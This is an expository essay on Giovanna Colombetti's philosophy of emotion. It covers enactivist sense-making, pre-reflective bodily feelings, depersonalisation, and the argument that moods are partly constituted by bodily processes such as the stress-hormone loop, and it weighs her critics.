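# Giovanna Colombetti on moods, background feelings and bodily self-awareness

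## The ideas behind Colombetti's account of feeling

Giovanna Colombetti is a philosopher at the University of Exeter who studies emotions, moods and feelings, and the living body's role in them. In 2011 she published a paper on how people feel their bodies during an emotion, mostly without attending to them. In a 2017 paper she argued that moods are not only in the brain. Her book *The Feeling Body* (2014) came out of a research project on emotion and embodiment that she led from 2010 to 2014, according to her staff page, *Professor Giovanna Colombetti*.

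Colombetti developed these views in opposition to a common picture of emotion in psychology, in which the mind judges a situation and the body then reacts. The psychologist Magda Arnold gave this picture its modern form in 1960 with the notion of appraisal. On her account, a person who appraises something as dangerous comes to fear it because of that appraisal. William James had held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Arnold objected that neither his theory nor its behaviourist rivals could explain why the same situation stirs different emotions in different people, which she attributed to differences in how they interpret it. In *Enaction, sense-making and emotion*, Colombetti (2010) agrees that emotion involves evaluation, but she rejects the appraisal theorists' view that evaluation is a separate intellectual process to which the body merely responds. She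 holds that the whole organism evaluates, and she turns to very simple forms of life to show how anything could evaluate without an intellect.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

Enactivism is the view that a living organism brings forth, or "enacts", cognition in dealing with its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) to oppose the idea that knowing the world means having a complete and accurate copy of it in one's head. The stock example is a bacterium that swims towards the part of the water where sugar is more concentrated.

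Enactivists start from how a bacterium keeps itself alive. It constantly renews the conditions of its own survival, for instance by exchanging matter with the water, and so maintains a boundary between itself and everything else. Humberto Maturana and Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that any system that produces itself in this way has a point of view. Because it must keep itself going, some things around it are good for it and others bad. Whether sugar is good for a bacterium depends on both the sugar and how the bacterium lives off its surroundings, so an organism with another way of life would find other things good in the same water. Enactivists say that an organism engages in sense-making when it distinguishes what is good or bad for its own continuation.

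Ezequiel Di Paolo thought the argument was incomplete. In 2005 he pointed out that a system that only maintains itself can register sugar as good and a lack of sugar as bad, but can't register anything as better. He therefore added adaptivity, the organism's capacity to monitor and regulate itself with respect to the conditions under which it stays alive. For an adaptive bacterium, one concentration of sugar can be good, a higher one better, and a third too low to survive on. Colombetti adopts this amendment because it lets her speak of preferences even in a single cell.

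A biochemist can describe the bacterium's swimming as a chain of events in receptors and molecular motors, without mentioning good or bad. But in an interview, netn.fi's *From the Embodied Mind to Incorporated Objects*, Colombetti says that unless we assign the bacterium a perspective, we fail to understand what it is and does as a living system. This is a claim about what it takes to understand an organism, so it cannot be settled by measuring the bacterium. Accepting it leads to the conclusion that life is sufficient for mind, and that a creature can have a simple mind without a brain.

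Colombetti told netn.fi that human sense-making takes new forms, shaped by the brain, language and culture, and that people share with the simplest organisms only the fact that they are precarious systems maintaining their own organisation. If the enactivists are right about bacteria, evaluation can occur without an intellect. But this does not show that a frightened person's body helps to evaluate the danger, and Colombetti has to argue for that from human experience and physiology.

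### Why cognition comes out as affective

In the interview, Colombetti calls the step from sense-making to affect "really quite simple". By "affective" she means, most generally, not indifferent. The bacterium's sense-making is cognitive because it involves discriminating between what serves the bacterium and what does not. The same process is also affective because the bacterium discriminates according to its needs, whereas a thermometer registers hot and cold with nothing at stake. In the 2010 chapter, Colombetti wrote that her account leaves "no room for emotionless cognition". She also found support in the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who describe emotion as a way for organisms to regulate themselves and adapt.

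The claim that cognition is affective follows largely from how the terms are defined. If cognition is sense-making, and sense-making is telling what is good for oneself from what is bad, then cognition is affective and no further evidence is needed. But a psychologist who reserves "cognition" for things like recalling a telephone number has not yet been given a reason to think that recalling it is an affective act.

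In a review of *The Feeling Body*, Craig DeLancey makes a related complaint about Colombetti's vocabulary. He accepts that organisms have purposes, and thinks it reasonable and helpful to describe the world as an organism meets it in terms of those purposes. But he is perplexed that she takes rich terms one expects from a psychologist studying humans, such as "concerns" and "inferences", and applies them to "bacteria, molds, and sponges". He writes that this invites misunderstanding, though he grants that she inherited the terms and may need them to talk with other enactivists. He also worries about how her account could be tested. Enactivists about vision can predict that another sense will become somewhat like sight if it interacts with the world in similar ways, and researchers are testing such predictions. DeLancey could think of no test that would distinguish Colombetti's account of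 emotional episodes from its main rival, the theory that humans share a set of basic emotions across cultures.

Colombetti can answer the first complaint by pointing out that she does not credit microbes with feelings. She wrote in 2010 that saying the simplest organisms have values and preferences does not imply that all living things have fear, anger or happiness. In *The Feeling Body*, she calls the basic lack of indifference "primordial affectivity". Patrick Seniuk (2015), in his review of the book, quotes her as saying that the simplest living systems are sensitive to what matters to them, and "in this sense they are affective". Seniuk stresses that she does not claim that all of them are conscious.

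Colombetti's reply answers the charge, but her own wording still invites it. The 2010 chapter borrows the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll for the meaningful surroundings of an organism, bacteria included, and defines it as the environment "experienced by the animal". In *The Enactive Approach To Emotions*, a summary of her work from 2014, Colombetti even remarks in passing that very simple organisms "can be said to have emotions". A reader who takes "experienced" and "emotions" in their everyday senses will reach the conclusion DeLancey feared.

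Colombetti's account has to explain how a bacterium's lack of indifference, which need not feel like anything, leads to states that do. She holds that this primordial affectivity makes the richer forms possible, along a continuum that runs up to human emotions. In *A Dynamic Expedition through the Affective Landscape*, a friendly review of Colombetti's book, Mog Stapleton doubts that this will persuade anyone who does not already believe that life and mind are continuous. Stapleton adds that this is a version of the old problem of how matter gives rise to consciousness, which nobody else has solved either, and that little else in the book depends on solving it.

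Colombetti concludes in the 2014 summary that because nonliving things do not strive to maintain themselves, there is no reason why they should care about anything. If so, giving a machine a robot body would not be enough to make it care.

### Emotion, mood and feeling

Affectivity in this broad sense makes possible what people ordinarily call emotions and moods. A being indifferent to everything would have neither. In *The Embodied and Situated Nature of Moods*, Colombetti (2017) follows many philosophers in distinguishing the two by whether the state is about something in particular. Anger at a neighbour, fear of a snake and worry about the results of a referendum are emotions. Irritation, elation and simply "being down" are moods, because they are not about anything in particular.

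Psychologists more often distinguish emotions from moods by duration, with emotions passing within minutes and moods lasting for hours or days. Colombetti notes that many of them do not distinguish neatly between the two. Classifying a state by its duration usually gives the same result as classifying it by whether it is about something, but not always. A grudge against a neighbour is an emotion by the aboutness test, even though it may last for years. Gloom that settles on someone at waking may lift by breakfast, but if it was never about anything, the same test makes it a mood. Everyday words do not help much, since "anger" covers both fury at an insult and general grumpiness.

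An irritable person finds the queue, the weather and the telephone annoying in turn, and some philosophers conclude that a mood is about the world as a whole. The words "in particular" in Colombetti's definition leave room for this view, because she says only that moods relate to the world in a different way from emotions. Stapleton reports that in the book Colombetti compares background affect to a climate zone and emotional episodes to the weather that the climate allows. On this picture, an irritable mood makes an outburst at the neighbour more likely without being directed at him beforehand.

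A feeling is the experienced side of an emotion or mood. Suppose a walker comes upon a snake. Her fear is an emotion, which in Colombetti's account is a pattern of the whole organism involving the brain, the muscles and the nerves that control the heart and gut. She never notices much of that activity, but she does experience the pounding in her chest and the urge to spring back, and this experience is bodily feeling. If she stays jumpy for the rest of the afternoon and starts at every stick, she is in a mood, which she also feels.

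Seniuk thinks the book leaves it unclear how feeling and emotion are related. He writes that Colombetti recognises that a bodily feeling need not have the body as its object, but does not explain how emotions relate to such feelings. His criticism is relevant to the 2011 paper, which is about these feelings. To follow it, readers first need to know what it could mean to be aware of oneself without making oneself an object.

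### Awareness before reflection, and the lived body

Phenomenologists, philosophers who describe experience as it is lived through, call this pre-reflective self-awareness. Jean-Paul Sartre's example is a man counting the cigarettes in a case. His attention is on the cigarettes, not on himself or his counting. Yet if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting." Sartre infers that he was aware of his counting all along, without observing it. His self-awareness becomes reflective when he turns his attention to the counting itself, perhaps to check whether he has skipped a cigarette.

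Dan Zahavi, a contemporary phenomenologist, treats this first kind of awareness as a condition of having experiences, because without it there would be nothing it is like to undergo them. Every creature that has conscious experience therefore has this awareness, including animals that could never reflect on it. The bacterium's lack of indifference is more basic and does not by itself amount to such awareness.

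The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* presents the main argument for the idea as an objection to theories on which a mental state is conscious only because a second state takes it as its object. If the second state must also be conscious, it needs a third, and so on. Defenders of these theories stop the regress by allowing the second state to be unconscious. Phenomenologists reply that it is then mysterious why adding one unconscious state to another would produce an experience. They conclude that awareness of an experience is part of the experience itself. Uriah Kriegel agrees that the awareness is built in but finds their version mysterious too. He holds that an experience represents itself along with its object, and he would accept an awareness with no object only as a last resort.

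José Luis Bermúdez and Barry Dainton raise an objection that matters more for Colombetti. They suspect that the sense of an experience as one's own is a by-product of reflecting on it. In Sartre's example, a man who is counting says so only after someone has asked him. Phenomenologists respond that they posit no extra sensation, only that the counting is present to the man from the inside. Still, they concede that reflection comes slightly after the experience and changes it to some degree. People have to reflect to report a bodily feeling they were not attending to, so their descriptions of such feelings are indirect evidence.

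As the man counts the cigarettes, he pushes them aside with a finger without first having to look for the finger. He knows where the cigarettes are in relation to himself and that he can reach them. Edmund Husserl called the body in this role *Leib*, the lived body through which a person perceives and acts, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty made it central to his account of perception. The man is aware of it mainly as a sense of what he can do. If he notices a stain on the finger and holds it up to the light, he makes the same finger an object, part of what Husserl called the *Körper*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example of tacit bodily awareness. Someone pushed from behind while walking down the street feels at once that she has lost control of her movement, which suggests that she had some sense of controlling it before.

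Colombetti applies this distinction to feeling. In *Bodily Feeling in Depersonalisation* (2012), she and Matthew Ratcliffe argued that psychologists and philosophers often treat bodily feelings as having the body, or a part of it, as their object, and so overlook the body as a subject of experience. Colombetti had already applied the same idea to emotion in *Varieties of pre-reflective self-awareness* (2011), where she divided bodily feelings into those in the foreground and those in the background of experience, and counted both as pre-reflective.

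## How the body is felt during emotion

William James wrote in 1884 that a person feels every bodily change in an emotion, "acutely or obscurely", the moment it occurs. In her 2011 paper, Colombetti starts from this remark and asks how feeling one's body acutely differs from feeling it obscurely. She wants to describe how the body feels in an emotion when people do feel it. She does not defend James's theory that such feelings are the emotion, or claim that they are necessary or sufficient for one.

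### Foreground and background feelings

A foreground bodily feeling stands out in experience. It can have a definite place, like a knot in the stomach, or spread through the whole body, like the heaviness of grief. It can come from the viscera, as a pounding heart does, or from the muscles and movement, as when someone jumps for joy. A person can have such a feeling without stopping to examine her body. Someone who runs into an old friend, for example, can feel a rush of warmth while looking at the friend the whole time.

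Colombetti illustrates background feelings with a cyclist who is afraid of a dog behind her. The cyclist attends to the dog and getting away from it, not to her legs or her breathing. Yet her body affects how the dog appears to her. If her body felt strong enough to kick the dog away, the dog would seem less dangerous. Colombetti concludes that the cyclist feels her body as vulnerable and experiences this vulnerability mainly as the dog's menace.

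The thought experiment supports this conclusion only if the cyclist feels her weakness. Knowing that she could not fight off a dog might be enough to make it frightening, even without that feeling. The feeling is easier to recognise in an example from *Bodily Feeling in Depersonalisation*, Colombetti's paper with Ratcliffe. A passenger with a flight to catch is on a delayed train that is crawling along. She checks her watch, looks out of the window to judge the speed, and listens to the conductor's announcements. She pays no attention to her body, but the whole situation has an urgency that includes a sense of tightness and confinement. Likewise, a roller coaster rider may think only about the coming drop and experience the strength of her bodily feelings as the intensity of the ride.

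The commentary *Phenomenology of feelings* suggests why the body tends to recede in emotion. Tiredness or joint pain plausibly feels so distinctly bodily because its function is to get people to do something about their bodies, whereas fear of a dog calls for doing something about the dog. The commentary allows exceptions, such as the chest pain that Proust describes at the news of a death.

### Four similar ideas

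Antonio Damasio had already used the term "background feeling" to mean the feel of the body's state between emotions. The cyclist's background feeling in his sense would give way once she became afraid, whereas in Colombetti's sense it is part of being afraid.

The phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch placed awareness of the body in the "margin" of consciousness, which contains whatever is present to a person but irrelevant to her current concern. Someone working through a proof may be marginally aware of how she is sitting, but the proof would look the same to her if she sat differently. The cyclist does not attend to her feeling of weakness either, but it affects how she sees the dog.

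Sartre described a man reading late at night with aching eyes. While the man is absorbed in the book, he notices the pain only in how the words tremble on the page. Sartre says that the reader passes over his body towards the book. Colombetti objects that people can feel their bodies without attending to them, so the body need not be passed over. She and Sartre may disagree less than this suggests. *Sartre on Bodily Transparency* argues that for Sartre our primary awareness of our own bodies is "non-positional", meaning that it does not take the body as its object. A man counting his cigarettes is aware of his counting in the same way. If that interpretation is right, Sartre's reader is aware of his eyes, and the remaining question is whether this awareness feels bodily.

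Ratcliffe's "existential feelings" are broader than Colombetti's background feelings. *Bodily Feeling in Depersonalisation* describes them as ways of finding oneself in the world that limit what else one can experience. If the world seems to have lost all practical significance, for example, nothing in it can seem urgent or enticing. The cyclist's feeling of vulnerability colours one encounter with a dog, whereas an existential feeling would determine whether she could experience anything as a threat.

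### A difference of degree

Colombetti classes both foreground and background feelings as pre-reflective and says that they differ in how prominent the body is in experience. When the cyclist's heart pounds, she is still afraid of the dog and is not studying her heart. She would be reflecting on her body if she began to count the beats or to wonder whether they were normal.

Colombetti disagrees with Drew Leder, who argued in *The Absent Body* (1990) that the body tends to disappear from experience while people are using it. His examples include a skilled driver who "forgets" her movements while listening to music. Colombetti and Ratcliffe accept that this sometimes happens, but deny that it happens whenever attention is on the world. Colombetti also disagrees with the psychologists John Lambie and Anthony Marcel, who in 2002 distinguished emotion experience focused on oneself from that focused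 on the world. She thinks their account does not adequately cover someone like the cyclist, who feels her body while focused on the world.

Colombetti draws on Dorothée Legrand's work on dancers to support the claim that a body can be prominent without being an object. A dancer may be vividly aware of her moving body without observing it as a thing. But Legrand and Ravn (2009), in *Perceiving subjectivity in bodily movement*, class this experience as a form of reflective access, distinct from pre-reflective bodily consciousness, even though they agree that dancers can experience their bodies as physical without turning them into things. *Letting the body find its way* argues for an additional level of "bodily reflection" to account for performers who say they let the body lead. If a person can reflect on her body while still experiencing it as a subject, Colombetti cannot infer that a feeling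 is pre-reflective just because the person is not treating her body as a thing.

In their paper, Colombetti and Ratcliffe distinguish feelings more finely, calling a feeling "noematic" when the person is aware of her body or part of it, and "noetic" when she is aware of something else through her body. Someone who runs her hand along a table feels the texture of the surface, and still experiences her hand as the thing doing the touching. If she then notices that her hand is cold, she has a noematic feeling. A person can have a noematic feeling without attending to it, and when she does attend to it, she may not have chosen to. A sudden cramp in the foot draws her attention involuntarily, whereas if she stops typing and deliberately scans her body, she may notice hunched shoulders and cold feet. Colombetti and Ratcliffe avoid calling the cramp "reflective" because they think the word suggests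 a voluntary act.

By this standard, a heartbeat that the cyclist cannot help noticing can be an object of her awareness without her having reflected on it. That preserves the claim that foreground feelings are pre-reflective, but it weakens the idea that they differ from background feelings only in degree. Being aware *of* one's heart and being aware of a dog *through* one's body seem to be different relations to the body, and making a feeling stronger does not obviously turn one into the other. Colombetti did not treat the two distinctions as the same. *Varieties of bodily feelings in emotion experience*, the abstract of a talk, first sets out the noematic and noetic kinds and then proposes to compare them with foreground and background feelings.

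### Being absorbed

Colombetti uses her distinction to argue against accounts which imply that people absorbed in an activity hardly notice their bodies. A pianist absorbed in a piece may strongly feel her arms, her fingers and the swaying of her torso without stopping to examine them or being distracted from the music. David Sudnow, a sociologist who taught himself to improvise jazz at the piano, wrote a book, *Ways of the Hand*, about what his hands did as he learned. His hands were conspicuous to him even while he was absorbed in improvising, though the book may make them seem more so than they were when he played.

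Colombetti's other example is the dull task of entering marks. Someone doing it may barely feel her body, but that hardly shows that she is more deeply absorbed than the pianist was in the music. How prominent the body is in experience therefore seems a poor measure of absorption. The body's prominence depends more on the activity and on whether moving well is part of its aim.

### Could the body go unfelt?

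In *The Emotions* (2000), the philosopher Peter Goldie describes a driver who sees an out-of-control car coming towards him on the wrong side of the road. He swerves quickly and skilfully. He notices his cold sweat, white knuckles and pounding heart only after he has stopped. Looking back, he agrees that he was afraid while swerving, though he did not feel fear then.

A follower of James can reply that the driver felt his body all along but was not reflecting on it. Tom Cochrane, in *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience*, changes the example to block this reply. He supposes that the driver has a condition like blindsight, in which people respond to things they report not seeing. The driver's nervous system monitors and guides his bodily responses, but he cannot feel them. Cochrane thinks this driver is still afraid, because his body protects him just as well as before and he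 is still conscious of the oncoming car as a danger. People often describe frightening events without mentioning their bodies, saying, for instance, that everything slowed down or that the weapon filled their attention. Cochrane concludes that emotion does not require bodily feelings.

Colombetti never said that it did, so the conclusion does not contradict her, but the argument could still undermine her description of the cyclist. If awareness of the situation can be frightening by itself, a feeling of vulnerability might contribute nothing to the dog's menace. Cochrane also insists that feeling something happen in one's body and attending to a danger are distinct experiences, whereas on Colombetti's account the cyclist has both in one experience.

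But Cochrane concedes that the numb driver would lose "an intuitive sense of the affordances offered by his body", that is, of what his body enables him to do. This helps Colombetti, because in the cyclist's case the same sense makes the dog look more or less dangerous. Cochrane also suggests that feeling whether one has the strength to escape might determine whether one flees or freezes. So both drivers may be afraid, but the car may not look the same to them. Cochrane's example counts against the view that fear requires bodily feeling, but it does not show that bodily feelings make no difference to the fear of someone who has them.

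### Looking for unattended feelings

Background feelings exist only if people can experience what they are not attending to, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, contrasts "rich" views, on which a person constantly experiences many things at once, with "thin" views, on which she experiences only one or a few. He argues that the existing arguments all beg the question. Defenders of thin views, for example, cite experiments in which people fail to notice something in plain sight, but someone who holds a rich view can reply that those people experienced it without noticing it. Introspection does not help much, because asking oneself whether one feels one's feet draws attention to them.

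One way to reduce this problem is to catch people unprepared. *Toward a Phenomenology of Feelings* (Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge, 2012) drew on decades of work in which volunteers carried a beeper that sounded at random, typically six times in a sampling day. At each beep, they noted what, if anything, they had been experiencing just before it. A researcher interviewed them about these moments within 24 hours, and the volunteers improved with practice over several days.

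Many of the feelings the volunteers described were bodily. A man who was annoyed with a friend felt a diffuse tightness through his body, strongest in his chest. In other feelings they could detect nothing bodily. One woman was excited about her boyfriend's visit and felt tingling in her torso and arms, while another was just as vividly excited about the same prospect and felt nothing in her body. The most awkward case for James is Yolanda, who was angry and sad after a telephone call with her former boyfriend. After the beep she realised that her fists were clenched, her heart was pounding and she was crying. She had experienced none of this at the moment of the beep.

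Yolanda's report fits Cochrane's view that people can have an emotion without feeling their bodies, but it does not rule out a faint background feeling. When Heavey and colleagues write that no sensation was present, they mean that they were prepared to find one and did not. They also caution that all the observations come from their own group and that they cannot say how common each kind of experience is.

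Two of their cases come closer to what Colombetti describes. Dalia had been angry with a friend all day, but at the beep she was absorbed in her calculus homework. The anger came back at once, with the same heat around her heart and slight choking in her throat. The researchers infer that the feeling had continued outside her awareness. That would not make it a background feeling in Colombetti's sense, because such a feeling must colour what the person is experiencing, and Dalia reported only the page and the symbols she was saying to herself. Jeanine, who was reading *Romeo and Juliet*, is a better match. She was unsure whether she had been feeling a longing for a passionate relationship or the longing had only tinged the way she read, but she did not connect it with her body.

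Experimenters could try to settle the matter by altering people's bodies and asking how the world looks to them. Suppose tired cyclists rated dogs as more dangerous than rested cyclists did. This would show that the state of the body affects how people see danger, but not that they feel that state. Tiredness might affect how the cyclists see the dogs without their feeling it, just as the numb driver's body responds to the car without his feeling it. Asking the cyclists to attend to their tiredness would not help either, since Colombetti and Ratcliffe hold that attending to a feeling can change it. According to *Attention in Bodily Awareness*, someone who attends to an itchy bite on her foot is usually not conscious of the rest of her body at the same time. A cyclist who attended to her legs might therefore lose the feeling of general weakness she was trying to find.

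Better evidence would come from people whose bodies still respond but who no longer feel those responses. If the world looked different to them, that would suggest that the feeling had contributed to how it looked before. Cochrane mentions that some severe cases of alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions, might resemble his imagined driver. Depersonalisation may be another example of bodily responses that go unfelt.

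### When the body feels like someone else's

People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves and their bodies. They may feel like robots, or as if they were watching themselves in a film, though they know they are not. The world often looks flat or unreal, and their emotions are muted. An episode can last seconds or years. *Bodily Feeling in Depersonalisation* sets out to explain why sufferers feel estranged from a body they still recognise as their own.

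Colombetti and Ratcliffe propose that sufferers lose part of their noetic feeling. They no longer feel the body as that through which they meet the world, so things around them stop inviting action and seem like painted scenery. Sufferers often check their bodies obsessively, but this does not help, because looking at one's hand does not restore the ability to feel things through it. They also cannot help noticing the body, but they experience it as a *Körper*, a physical thing. Because it feels strange, they attend to it even more, which deepens their detachment. Sufferers sometimes slap or pinch themselves, and moderate pain and exercise can ease the symptoms. Colombetti and Ratcliffe suggest that such sensations and activities may restore a sense of the body as alive and feeling.

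The account also has to explain why sufferers still regard the body as theirs. The authors argue that some noetic feeling survives, since sufferers rarely complain about their sense of touch, react quickly to sudden noises, and still feel fear and anxiety. The evidence from touch is the strongest, because telling by hand that one surface is smoother than another involves feeling through the hand. The reaction to noise is weaker evidence, because it shows that the body is alert, but Cochrane's driver would react quickly too. The surviving anxiety could mean that some bodily feeling remains, as the authors think, or that anxiety can occur without it.

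Depersonalisation therefore fits Colombetti's view that the felt body colours the world, but it does not test that view. People report that their bodies feel remote and that the world looks unreal, and the loss of noetic feeling is an interpretation of those reports. The change in how the world looks might come before the change in how the body feels, or both might have a common cause. Colombetti and Ratcliffe also suspect that the name covers several experiences. They point out that depersonalisation accompanies both schizophrenia, in which people may feel detached from their bodies, and melancholia, in which people's bodies can feel painfully heavy and too much their own. *Exploration of self- and world-experiences in depersonalization traits* (2022), a qualitative study of people with high levels of such experiences, found the expected disembodiment, but also less familiar features, such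 as time seeming to pass faster, which a loss of bodily feeling does not obviously explain.

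## What moods are made of: brain, body and surroundings

How a mood feels does not reveal which physical processes make it up. In her 2017 paper on moods, Colombetti asked which physical processes constitute a mood, rather than just influence it. Many neuroscientists answer that the brain is the physical basis, or "core machinery", of moods. She cites an article titled "Where in the brain is depression?", and a neuroscientist who refereed her paper insisted that affective states are in the brain and that the body only modulates them.

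Colombetti accepts that the brain is necessary for moods in any organism that has a brain, but she denies that moods have their physical basis in the brain alone.

### Not a sealed jar

Changes in brain chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline accompany changes in mood. Colombetti points out that these chemicals are not isolated from the rest of the body. Too much or too little sugar in the blood affects both brain chemistry and mood. When someone is ill, immune cells in the body release proteins called cytokines, which reach the brain and cause fatigue and low mood. Noradrenaline carries signals between neurons, but it is also a hormone that the adrenal glands release into the blood. The gut makes about 95 per cent of the body's serotonin.

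The serotonin figure supports her less than it seems. Very little of the serotonin made in the gut crosses from the blood into the brain, which makes its own supply from the amino acid tryptophan. The gut may still affect the brain in other ways, for instance by changing how much tryptophan is available.

Colombetti also repeats the once-standard claim that depressed people have less serotonin. In 2022 Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reviewed the main lines of research on serotonin and depression and found no consistent evidence that low serotonin causes depression. Other psychiatrists disputed their methods. If Moncrieff is right, Colombetti loses an example, but this doesn't undermine her argument, since she was already warning against explaining a mood by the level of a chemical in the brain.

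Colombetti left gut bacteria out of the 2017 paper as too complicated, but took them up two years later with Eder Zavala, who works on mathematical models of hormone systems. In *Are emotional states based in the brain?*, Colombetti and Zavala (2019) describe mice raised without any microorganisms. Under stress, these mice released unusually large amounts of stress hormones, and giving them particular strains of bacteria changed the response. Faecal transplants from anxious-acting mice made calmer mice explore less. In humans, some studies found that probiotics lowered cortisol or kept it from rising under stress, but reviewers of the research on depression still wanted more double-blind trials. Colombetti and Zavala also report a critique by Hooks and colleagues, who objected to simplistic conclusions and bold talk of bacteria "controlling" behaviour. The mouse experiments are good evidence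 that gut bacteria can influence the stress response, but they fall far short of showing that bacteria are part of anyone's mood.

### How stress unfolds

Colombetti's main example is stress, because physiologists understand it much better than they understand grumpiness or elation. Suppose a man alone at home hears someone trying the back door. His hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, sets off two responses. The fast one runs through the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Nerve endings and the inner part of the adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline, and his heart speeds up almost at once.

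The slower response works through hormones in the blood. The hypothalamus releases a hormone called CRH, which stimulates the pituitary gland, just below the brain, to release another, ACTH. ACTH travels to the outer part of the adrenal glands and makes them release cortisol, which rises after 15 to 30 minutes. Cortisol changes how the body uses glucose and reduces inflammation. It also makes the hypothalamus and pituitary release less CRH and ACTH, so the response subsides if the noise was only a neighbour at the wrong house. If the threat continues, cortisol helps produce a longer-term state of stress. In chronic stress, these hormones alter the structure of parts of the brain, including the hippocampus and the amygdala.

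By Colombetti's own test, the man at first has an emotion, because he is afraid of whoever is at the door. This first reaction is the best-understood part of her main example, but it is also the part least like a mood. Stress looks more like a mood in someone who has been overworked for weeks and is tense about nothing in particular.

Colombetti and Zavala do not think this matters much, because they doubt that moods and emotions have separate kinds of physical basis. Drawing partly on the psychologist Paul Ekman, they suggest that moods make particular emotions more likely by creating bodily conditions that lower the threshold for them. If an overworked man's stress is partly bodily, an account of his outbursts that mentioned only his brain would not fully explain why he gets angry so easily. They offer this as a possible explanation. Because brain and body always interact, Colombetti infers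 that the body is involved in everyday moods, but she says more evidence is needed.

### Does the brain run the response?

Colombetti and Zavala distinguish two things people may mean when they say that emotions are based in the brain. The "brain-sufficient" claim is that brain processes alone make up an emotional state. The neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson imply this when they define emotions as "internal brain states" that cause changes in the body. The "brain-master" claim is that bodily processes are also part of the state, but the brain starts and controls them. The stress researcher Bruce McEwen, for example, called the brain "the master regulator" of the hormonal and immune systems.

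Experiments on the brain cannot establish either claim. Damage to the amygdala impairs fear, and activating certain neurons in a rodent's amygdala makes the animal freeze. This shows that the amygdala matters for fear. But the rest of the body was still in place, so the experiments did not show that the brain could produce fear without it.

Colombetti and Zavala challenge the view that the brain is the master by pointing to feedback from cortisol and to its hourly rhythm. Cortisol and related hormones rise and fall roughly every hour, on top of a daily cycle that peaks just before waking. Researchers once supposed that the hypothalamus set the hourly rhythm, but in 2010 a mathematical model predicted that feedback between the pituitary and adrenal glands could produce it. In later animal experiments, the pulses continued even when pulsed signals from the brain were blocked.

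Colombetti and Zavala conclude that the rhythm is independent of the brain, which is a little too strong. In the model, the glands still need a steady signal from the hypothalamus, and blocking the pulses in a signal does not stop the signal altogether. The brain may therefore keep the glands active without setting their rhythm.

The rhythm affects how an animal responds to stress. In the late 1990s, researchers exposed rats to a sudden noise and found a larger hormonal response when the rats' hormone levels were rising than when they were falling. Later studies found that behaviour differed too, with male rats more aggressive towards an intruder while their hormone levels were rising. Colombetti and Zavala mention in a footnote that in humans, the same dose of cortisol given in different rhythms changed how the brain responded to emotional stimuli.

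A defender of brain-master can still say that the brain determines whether something counts as a threat. A rat that cannot hear the noise will not respond to it, whatever its hormones are doing. But the brain does not determine the strength of the response alone, and "master" is misleading because other organs also regulate the brain.

### Influence or ingredient?

Evidence that the adrenal glands influence stress is not enough to show that they are part of it, just as a hot radiator can influence a sleeper's dreams without being part of the dreaming. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have raised this objection to the "extended mind", the view that mental processes sometimes include things outside the head, such as a notebook. Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), a blog post that carries the abstract of a paper by Aizawa, describes the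 faulty argument as moving from the observation that something in the body or the environment influences a cognitive process to the conclusion that the influence is itself a cognitive process. The argument still fails when the influence runs both ways, since foxes and rabbits regulate each other's numbers without the foxes being part of the rabbit population.

Both of Colombetti's papers on the physiology of moods contain replies to this kind of objection, though neither discusses Adams and Aizawa. In 2017 she asked why someone who limits the basis of stress to the brain should not limit it further, to a few neurons in the hypothalamus or even one, and call the rest of the brain background. Neuroscientists already treat loops of activity across several brain regions as a single basis. If those regions count because they are linked in a loop, the adrenal glands should count as well.

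A neuroscientist can answer by naming something the brain regions do that the glands don't. Perhaps only the brain evaluates the threat, or only the brain produces the feeling. Without such a difference, drawing the boundary at the skull is arbitrary. But Colombetti needs a boundary too, since daylight helps set the daily cortisol cycle and few people would call the sun part of their mood.

Colombetti and Zavala compare stress to digestion, which does not happen only in the stomach, since saliva begins to break food down in the mouth and the pancreas supplies enzymes. The comparison is persuasive because everyone agrees that digestion is the breaking down of food, and saliva does some of that. People agree less about what stress is. If being stressed means that the whole organism is mobilising to deal with a threat, then releasing cortisol is part of the mobilising. If it means feeling on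 edge, the glands that release cortisol may only help to cause the feeling.

Colombetti and Zavala use "stress" in the wider sense, and say that a person can be stressed without feeling it. Someone who thinks moods are essentially felt could therefore accept all of their physiological claims and still reject their conclusion. People whose adrenal glands have failed take cortisol as tablets, and their bodies cannot raise it when a threat appears. If they can still feel as harried as anyone else, a rise in cortisol is not necessary for feeling stressed, though other bodily changes might be.

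The two authors grant that the view that the brain alone is enough for a mood is still "a possible metaphysical option". They object that it fits badly with scientific explanations of stress, which have to include the body. But an explanation may have to include something that is only a cause of what it explains, not a part of it, just as an explanation of sunburn has to mention the sun.

Andy Clark, a leading defender of the extended mind, has suggested a stricter test that helps Colombetti more. He agrees that coupling is not enough and looks for a process whose own output feeds back to drive it. His example is a turbocharged engine, whose exhaust powers a turbine that forces more air into the engine. It would be odd to leave the turbine out of an account of what generates the car's power. Cortisol is similar, because the stress response produces it and it then regulates the response. By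 this test, there is a good case for counting the hormone loop as part of stress, at least in Colombetti and Zavala's wide sense, but the evidence about blood sugar shows only that it influences mood.

In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger call the dispute over causes and constituents "frustrating" because they think it can make little progress while each side starts from different intuitions about what a mind is. Colombetti and Zavala suggest that it may be wisest to stop looking for a fixed basis of stress. That would count against the view that the brain alone is sufficient, but it would also make it harder to say that the body is part of the basis.

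### Learning which moods to want

The 2017 paper also argues that moods are "situated", meaning that they are connected to the world in more ways than by reacting to it. One such connection is culture. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues studied the feelings people would ideally like to have, and found that North Americans valued excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese, who preferred calmer states such as contentment. The North Americans also sought excitement more often and tended to be more depressed when they did not achieve it. A person's mood can thus depend on whether she feels the way her culture has taught her to want to feel.

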